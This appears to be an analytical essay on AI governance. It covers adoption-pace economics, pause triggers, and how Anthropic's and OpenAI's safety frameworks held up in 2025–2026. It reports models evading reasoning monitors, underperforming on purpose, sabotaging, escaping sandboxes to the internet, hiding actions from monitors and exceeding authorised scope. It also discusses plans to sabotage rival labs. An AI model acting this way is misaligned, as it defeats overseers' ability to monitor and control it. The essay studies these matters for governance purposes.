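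Developers can't be counted on to wait, even when waiting is valuable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms racing to deploy AGI at the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them all equally, whether they lead or follow. Each firm compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following, so the harm from the catastrophe cancels out and doesn't affect when firms deploy. A developer can fully believe in the danger and still race, which is one reason to expect persuasion aimed at individual companies to fail.

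### Economic models of AI adoption

A few economists have modeled how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. Their models deal more with the initial choice of pace than with a fallback plan, but they show that the best pace depends heavily on where the evidence comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back. Society learns about this risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

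In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming and, if it does, would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best adoption path starts slowly, then accelerates, and reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

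In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes almost 60 years if the technology adds 1.8 percentage points to growth. Adoption is this slow, even though a better technology seems worth having sooner, for two reasons. They assume that damage rises with the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters. They get this result without assuming any special dislike of risk.

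Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover the harms of AI by using it. In his two-period model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to find any harm before the second.

Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but would do damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 35%. Without learning, nobody should adopt it, because the expected loss is 0.4. But full adoption for one period reveals whether it is harmful. If people can reverse adoption, they stop when they see harm and otherwise gain 1 in the second period. With a 10% discount on the future, the 65% chance of that gain is worth 0.585, which is more than the expected first-period loss of 0.4.

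Gans compares this with "lab learning", where the evidence comes from research, which takes time but doesn't require deployment. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes first-period adoption.

| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| Learning in the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

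Gans was mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for trying AI in order to learn depends on people having a second period in which to respond, so it can't justify an experiment that could end in extinction. The argument works much better for persuasion, because a group can lobby governments, see how they react and stop if it has to. It can't learn the same things by studying them from a distance.

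*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a model that includes both learning by use and learning by waiting. A regulator faces a firm that may know more about the dangers than the regulator does and may care less about the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the firm goes slower, it does so because it may benefit from caution when bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution too.

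If the set of technology levels is finite, the cap is also the only such policy that the regulator would never later want to replace, whatever the firm had done in the meantime. This matters for triggers because a group that writes a rule today may be tempted to abandon it when the trigger is met. However, the proof applies to a regulator that can impose a cap, and a research group that wants to stop its rivals cannot impose one.

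Waiting can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on how far development falls behind. He takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% risk of catastrophe if AI advances at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. That stretch takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can add up to 12 months before a rival catches up.

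In this scenario, operating the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy.

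He also finds a policy that works at 69% productivity. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. This policy cuts the risk of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

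These results are about a scenario, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. But they show that supporters of delay have to believe research will reduce the danger in the meantime, because a year's delay without research mostly just postpones the danger.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The probabilities here are invented, and the economists have the same problem. Acemoglu and Lensman write of a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their model needs. With Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee, the regulator doesn't have to guess what the firm knows or wants, but still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous.

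The formula can show which assumptions a claim depends on, even though it can't prove the claim. Suppose someone wants to start a shutdown today, rates its harm at 60 and thinks that half of all failures would show in time. By the formula, starting now is justified only if persuasion has at least a 75% chance of failing, and a critic can ask where the 75% comes from. If the person declines to give numbers, the decision still depends on them, but nobody else can check it.

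*Small errors can reverse the decision.* With a fallback that costs 30 and a *q* of 0.8, the break-even value of *p* is 0.68. The group should act if *p* is 0.70 and wait if it is 0.65, but no forecaster can tell those two values apart.

Near the break-even point, however, the wrong choice adds little to the expected loss. When *p* is 0.70, the expected loss is 30.8 from waiting and 30 from acting. Large errors that occur together are more worrying. Frightened people may overestimate the chance of failure and underestimate the loss from a drastic response. Suppose, with *q* still at 0.8, that a group believes *p* is 0.9 and *K* is 30, when the true values are 0.5 and 60. It expects a loss of 39.6 from waiting and 30 from acting, so it acts at once. The true loss from acting is 60, compared with an expected 34 from waiting.

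A group can protect itself by asking different people to estimate *p* and *K*, and by requiring a clear margin before it does anything irreversible. A required advantage of 10 points would have narrowly stopped this group from acting. But if the pessimists are right, the margin makes the group act late.

*Extreme stakes can justify acting on a small chance of failure.* If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, and the fallback still means a loss of 30, the group should act on a 3% chance of failure, even if waiting would let it catch nine failures in ten. If the loss were infinite, any chance above zero would be enough.

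But if the fallback might itself end in catastrophe, *K* must rise with the stakes. Suppose a shutdown has a 30% chance of failing to prevent extinction, or of causing it by starting a war. Then *K* is at least 3,000 on the new scale, and the group should act only if persuasion has more than an 81% chance of failing, the same threshold as for *X* = 100 and *K* = 30. When both choices can lead to the same disaster, its size cancels out, and the group has to compare probabilities instead.

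In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a related reply to the argument that AI should be restricted because extinction would be infinitely bad. They doubt that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that restricting research in democracies might not lower the overall risk if authoritarian states continued theirs.

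*Some acts shouldn't be part of a trade-off at all.* A person may hold that no private group should attack other countries' infrastructure, whatever the group forecasts. Giving the act a very high *K* misstates this view, because some value of *X* would still justify the act.

The arithmetic can rank the options that someone is willing to consider, but it can't show that an option belongs on the list. Anyone whose rule forbids a fallback should strike it out before doing the sum and look for another. A defender of the trade-off can reply that most people would let a rule give way if enough lives depended on it. But even someone who agrees has a practical reason to keep the rule. Fear is most likely to have distorted a group's estimates when the group feels sure that it must break the rule, and the rule doesn't depend on those estimates.

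### Spending to improve the choice

A group with a drastic fallback has options besides acting now and waiting. It can spend resources on better evidence, a less drastic fallback or a later deadline. Similarly, a firm in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* can pay a limited amount for a trial and learn how to use AI while putting off the full commitment.

Better evidence raises *q*, the share of failures the group would catch in time. Suppose that *p* is 0.5, the fallback carries a loss of 30 and *q* is only 40%. The expected loss from waiting is 36, so the group should act now. If it can raise *q* to 70%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 25.5. The group should then wait rather than begin the shutdown, as long as the improvement itself adds no more than 4.5 to the loss.

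A later deadline also changes *q*. In the deadline example above, a group that took 58 weeks to notice a failure had a 57% chance of finishing its fallback in time. If the whole 12-to-36-month range moves six months later, the chance rises to 82%.

Reducing the loss from a fallback is always good, but it can make the group more likely to use it. With *q* at 0.7, cutting that loss from 30 to 20 lowers the loss from waiting to 22 and the loss from acting to 20, so a group that was going to wait should now act at once. A group that wants to avoid sliding into Idea B should therefore usually spend on evidence before making the shutdown easier.

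*Radical Optionality* proposes a large programme of this kind for governments. Winter and Bullock think that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form it will take. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They argue for starting early because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

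Most of their measures would improve the evidence:

- Developers would report test results and security measures to the government. An abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
- Independent auditors would check whether companies' safety plans were adequate and whether the companies followed them.
- The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law.
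- Public testing bodies would get more money and staff, and could call on a reserve of outside experts in an emergency.

They also want better security for model weights, which preserves a fallback because a government can't restrict a model that a foreign power has already stolen. They also recommend rules that officials can update. A fixed number in a rule or a trigger can quickly go out of date. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system.

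They argue that even if the money for a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense a thousand times over. This resembles the argument from extreme stakes, but it is safer here because wasting a testing budget doesn't risk starting a war. It is less helpful for choosing between measures, since it would justify nearly all of them, and governments have limited experts and political attention.

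Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that gathering information and hiring staff give officials little power to abuse. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers because a government could use those to entrench itself or punish its enemies. This precaution is sensible, but it means their programme does much more to improve the evidence than to build a fallback.

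It also leaves the timing open. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers commented that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Even a government with excellent information needs a written trigger, because without one its officials will still argue about when to act.

Building this capacity also takes time. If a group won't act until a new reporting system is running, and that system takes 18 months to set up, the group's nine-month fallback can't finish before month 27. Under the original range of deadlines, the fallback would then have a 38% chance of finishing in time. The group needs a second trigger for those 18 months, based on the evidence it already has.

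## What AI companies did when their own triggers were met

A written trigger helps only if its owners obey it when it fires, and by then they may have strong reasons not to. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*: a course of action looks best when someone promises it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In a standard example, a government announces that it will never pay for flood defences on a certain plain, because it doesn't want anyone to live there. People who expect the government to protect their houses once they are built will build there anyway.

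An AI developer's promise to pause has the same weakness. The promise is easy to make and immediately earns trust from regulators, recruits and critics. When the trigger fires, the developer has already benefited from that trust, but by pausing it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would lose 40 by pausing and gain 10 from the reduced danger. It will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 30 by breaking it, through a damaged reputation, departing staff or fines. The loss from pausing usually grows as a company gains customers and investors, so a penalty that was large enough in 2023 may be too small in 2026.

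An AI company that can rewrite its own policy has nobody to hold it to the original when it wants to change it. Ulysses dealt with this problem, known as time inconsistency, by having his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens, with orders to ignore him when he begged to be untied.

A developer may also drop a promise because it has learned that the promise was a mistake. Outsiders find it hard to tell this from a developer wanting to escape its promise, since they rely on the developer to report what it has learned. One useful check is whether the developer already knew its reason for breaking the promise when it made the promise.

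### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with the safeguards Anthropic thought a model of a given ability would need. If Anthropic couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

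The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed a low risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. It added classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and limited how much data could leave its network, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. More than nine months later, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a randomised trial.

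So this trigger worked as a cautious designer would want. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger. Karnofsky also believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Many departments with other priorities had to contribute, and a public goal made it harder for any of them to neglect the work. But ASL-3 disrupted Anthropic's business fairly little, because the company could go on training and selling its models.

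The next levels would have been much harder to meet. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

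Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, before declaring that any model had reached those levels. GovAI describes the main changes.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
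| First threshold for automating AI research | A model that can fully replace an entry-level remote researcher | A model that compresses two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic owes at that threshold | An "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Work towards the goals in its own roadmap |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has better ones at a similar cost. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months. The report assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company chose to go ahead. If Anthropic bases that choice partly on how little risk it adds to what its competitors are already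 causing, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

### The reasons for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good, because some companies close behind it would see the pause as an opportunity. He also thought few people would take it as a warning. Anthropic expected to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that its models were safe or to convince others that they were dangerous. A company that stopped work during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm.

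He was also troubled that the old policy created an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. He had felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. The higher goals were also so far out of reach that they no longer motivated staff, who could try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far off.

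Some of these reasons were not new in 2026. Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop, which is why its first policy had an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky himself said that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. These reasons look like time inconsistency, since the company foresaw the problem and made the promise anyway. The grey zone is better evidence that the company learned something, because even a large trial did not settle the question of biological risk, which showed that dangerous capabilities do not appear at one clear threshold.

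However, a written trigger is most useful during a long period of doubt, because people could act on clear evidence without one.

GovAI compared three courses open to Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but invoke the exception for competitors, which would give it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency. GovAI's reviewers disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer the third course. They still thought something had been lost, because a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

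### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argued that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another.

Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. Some had said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models against state-backed hackers. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read it. Habryka later set up a prediction market on whether the commitments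 would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 the probability was near zero.

In Anthropic's defence, Hubinger replied that he had claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. He now agrees that people should put less weight on the theory behind such policies. Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by this point. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but he conceded that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

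A company's right to revise its commitments is a weak defence when it is criticised for withdrawing one. If it can withdraw a commitment whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient, outsiders learn only what the company currently intends. Employees who used the commitment to reassure critics presented it as more than a statement of current intentions.

Habryka and Zvi both accept that the old policy was unworkable, and neither thinks Anthropic should have paused just because it once said it would. But they want it to face consequences for making a promise it then broke. If outsiders let one broken promise pass, they reduce the penalty for breaking later ones, and in the example above, the developer kept its word only if that penalty was more than 30.

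### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI's triggers are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The framework has two important levels of capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
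- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. Its April 2025 edition also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to raise the issue.

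| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework called for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Unclear, because the definition covers a model that has the capability, not one that may have it |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Safeguards during development, if Astra was Critical |
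| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security rules | The same |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| 3 September | Began the release | The same |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It first responded quickly and cautiously, restricting Astra's access to networks and tools and monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

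It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 18 August, some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements and was running, while a significant number of other tasks were still waiting. This was allowed if OpenAI had by then specified what a Critical model needs; otherwise, it should have stopped everything. Nobody outside the company had the authority to say whether it had specified this.

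*Path to Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's evidence for the designation. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that browsers use to run web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

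In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so it declared its requirement met on the day the formal trigger fired. It had already restarted the large training run. These dates fit two interpretations. A defender could say that a trigger with a buffer should work this way, because OpenAI did the slow work after the first warning and was ready when confirmation came. But the dates would look the same if, as a sceptic could argue, a company that chooses when to announce a threshold will wait until the announcement is harmless.

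OpenAI planned to give Astra's strongest hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI admitted that this restriction would also hinder legitimate defensive work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the rest of the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days". The first release came 27 days after the first warning.

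Some of the safety evidence was good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests inspired by the attack on Hugging Face, Sol with its usual safeguards off tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. One of the company's main safeguards is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. Even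 so, a low rate of visible rule-breaking is less reassuring when the model is better at hiding it.

### The September pause and what followed

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got limited internet access. The pause covered both training and internal use of the company's most capable models.

The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting unknown software flaws and misconfigured services. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and cut its training environments off from the internet. It announced all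 this in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, about three weeks after training restarted.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

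OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to press reports in late September, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

These sacrifices count against the view that no company will ever slow down by itself. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading developer would pause or slow significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI's two training pauses came to 25 days, far short of the years that Anthropic's old policy might have required. The pauses also followed security incidents, while the Critical designation itself stopped very little. Zvi had said that he saw more hope in companies taking a stand when a situation arises than in their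 promising beforehand to take one, and OpenAI's record in 2026 fits that view fairly well.

OpenAI has one trigger that seems to meet nearly all the requirements. It covers training and testing in which the company's strongest models use tools. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The observable, the judge, the action, the deadline and the default are therefore all clear. The system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors, but each pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so the people in charge have little reason to argue with the trigger.

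### Why a costly trigger fires late

Suppose a developer would lose 100 units by releasing a dangerous model under normal safeguards. If declaring the model dangerous means adding safeguards, at a loss of 5, the developer should declare it as soon as the chance of danger passes 5%. If declaring it means a long pause, at a loss of 60, a developer looking after its own interests will wait until the chance passes 60%. The threshold is worded the same way in both cases, but the heavier consequence raises the chance of danger at which the developer will admit to having reached it.

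This can happen without anyone lying. Tests of dangerous capabilities involve many small decisions, such as how long to let a model try, how much help to give it and whether to count a near miss as a success. People who know that finding a dangerous capability would shut down their company's main project may make most of those decisions in ways that make finding one less likely.

The two companies' records are consistent with this. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold that required some safeguards, and it removed the promise that could have delayed it by years. OpenAI declared its highest cyber level, Critical, when doing so meant a few weeks' delay and a restricted release. A Critical rating also signals to customers that the model is powerful, which may have made it easier to announce. Two companies are far too few to prove this, but a planner with a drastic fallback should expect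 the same pressure.

Outsiders can find a company's self-assessment hard to interpret even when it is honest. The Michael Dukakis Institute thought OpenAI had disclosed unusually well about Astra, including unflattering facts. But it complained that OpenAI had set the threshold and the scale and done the assessment itself, so outsiders could not tell how "Critical" compared with any other developer's rating.

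Companies can also move the threshold. Anthropic did so with its first threshold for automated AI research, because a model could do a junior researcher's job long before it doubled the pace of the whole field. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also revising its framework now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023.

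When a model meets a trigger, its developer knows more about the danger than ever before but also has the strongest motive to change the trigger. Whether a change adds or removes requirements gives some indication of which of these explains it. OpenAI has so far described extra requirements, including a safety review before each new stage of development and "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Anthropic added reporting but removed an obligation to stop.

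### Rivals as a reason to continue

Anthropic's exception for competitors became broader with each major version. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

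Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. When it is unclear what rivals are doing, the new policy therefore favours less safety than the old one did.

Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI doesn't rely on that clause in its posts about Astra.

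Such exceptions have a serious purpose, because a careful developer that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But if every company has such an exception, each can point to the others to justify going ahead. Zvi expected the exception to become a nearly universal excuse.

The disagreement is partly about what the rivals want. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint restraint to a race. A promise to stop if the other side does can then help, especially if each side can check on the other. Karnofsky thinks this does not describe the AI industry in 2026, because some companies would rather race than see everyone hold back, and a conditional promise would not get those companies to stop.

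By contrast, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to make all developers prove their safeguards before passing a series of shared capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, and other tests. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out, and noted that OpenAI's own September pause had hurt it competitively. If they mean it, at least one of Anthropic's main rivals would prefer joint restraint. But it is only a proposal so far, and OpenAI would risk little by making it even if it expected others to refuse.

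### Getting used to it

A trigger can also weaken even if its wording stays the same. Each new kind of misbehaviour is alarming at first, but a year later people have studied it, no disaster has followed, and it seems like an ordinary engineering problem.

Some critics propose *retroactive if-then commitments*. They ask what commitment a careful person would have written in 2020. A plausible answer is that developers should pause if an AI system behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as though they had made this commitment, pausing until safety researchers agree on what precautions are needed and those precautions are in place. Their argument doesn't require proof that a system met the old condition, since the purpose was to stop when a system looked potentially dangerous.

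The attack on Hugging Face shows the force of this. In 2020, a scenario in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's systems would have sounded like an obvious reason to stop. In 2026, the developer paused some training for two weeks and released a more capable model less than two months after the attack. (That model had no part in it.)

The strongest objection is that people in 2020 knew too little about what deceptive AI would be like. They would probably have assumed that a system able to deceive its developers would be powerful in most other ways too, but the first deceptive models were clumsy enough for researchers to catch and study, as Christiano expected. An early pause would have delayed that research as well as the danger. Karnofsky argues more generally that a commitment written in ignorance can bind a company to actions that don't help, and can use up effort needed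 elsewhere.

Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who writes a "2020 commitment" in 2026 already knows which events have happened and can choose conditions that have been met. Real documents from the time are better evidence, but they often contain thresholds that nobody has reached, or terms too vague to tell whether a threshold has been met. The proposed way to end the pause is also weak, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and might never agree on what precautions are enough.

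These objections show that old triggers shouldn't always bind, but not that a company should be free to revise them whenever it likes. It could promise to publish the old condition, the evidence that changed its mind, and what it would have had to do under the old wording. It could also promise never to apply a revision to a model already in training. Karnofsky argued that changing Anthropic's policy at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal than changing it early, and by this standard Anthropic did better than a company that rewrites its rules just before a release. But an early change still lets a company escape a promise that it can see will soon become burdensome. Only someone without a stake in the outcome can judge whether the new evidence justifies the change.

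### Outside judges and the law

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, meaning outside experts who work inside a company and can see what its own staff see. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, which is also the weakness of the triggers they are supposed to protect.

In their pilot review, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood found ways for agents to evade monitoring, which OpenAI then had to fix. But there is no sign that they could stop OpenAI's training or delay its return until they had checked the fixes. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in November, the company makes such decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review them, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

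Anthropic's policy gives outsiders a narrow formal role. Every year a third party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. Independent reviewers must also examine a Risk Report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. Anthropic says broader review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI answers that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

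Legal duties are harder to drop. California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state seek fines if they don't. New York's RAISE Act, a broadly similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act spells out comparable duties, including safety and security reports. In the earlier arithmetic, fines raise the cost of breaking a promise.

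The laws do less to control what companies promise. Under California's law, each developer writes its own framework and can change it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The state can punish a company for ignoring its trigger, but the company can lawfully remove the trigger first. A developer must also disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. Karnofsky wrote in February that no jurisdiction had come close to requiring pauses in specified circumstances.

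A stronger law would set the threshold, or would let a company relax its own threshold only with a regulator's consent. Legislators would then struggle, as companies do, to choose a number that still makes sense two years later, and a regulator could be slow or timid. But the decision about whether a trigger had been met would no longer belong to the people who bear the consequences.

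## How a prepared fallback changes the behaviour of others and of its owner

A fallback can change events before anyone uses it. Recruits, rivals and governments respond to what a group is preparing to do, and the group itself may work differently once it has another option.

### Critch's case against the intention

Critch's objection to Idea B, in which an AI developer builds the means to destroy its rivals' hardware, is largely about the years before the attack. He had several methods in mind: hacking into competitors' systems to wipe their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, flooding the media with campaigns to get them closed down, or showing them a powerful weapon and telling them to stop "or else". He argued roughly as follows:

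1. A group with such a plan has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial attitude to the rest of the world.
2. These people don't trust neighbouring institutions, which then stop wanting to work with the group.
3. As the group grows, its members know one another less well. They begin to suspect colleagues with more ordinary opinions of wanting to abandon the plan.
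4. Staff leave and talk, so rivals learn that the group is willing to attack their property. They may also fear for their own safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people.
5. Frightened rivals grow more desperate to build AGI first and take more risks to do it.
6. If the group does obtain a powerful technology, its members feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. They may do something rash that makes extinction more likely.

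He concluded that these side effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from happening. In his second post he added that the group's own chief executive might worry too, because employees who would attack other companies for the greater good might one day slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against their employer.

Critch had no case to test these predictions on, because the leading AI companies didn't seem to have such a plan. A small, close-knit group might escape the internal suspicion, but it could hardly stop every former employee from talking.

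The sixth step damages a two-stage strategy the most because it weakens the trigger. A group may have promised to wait until persuasion fails, but its members can see that waiting gives competitors time to prepare.

### The comparison with persuading governments

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who conceded a year later that the world had moved marginally closer to a ban, thought Critch had left out the main comparison. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world has not banned it, despite frightening demonstrations and plenty of ideas for regulation. He thought a ban on dangerous AI would be much harder, because the hazards are less obvious and far more money is at stake.

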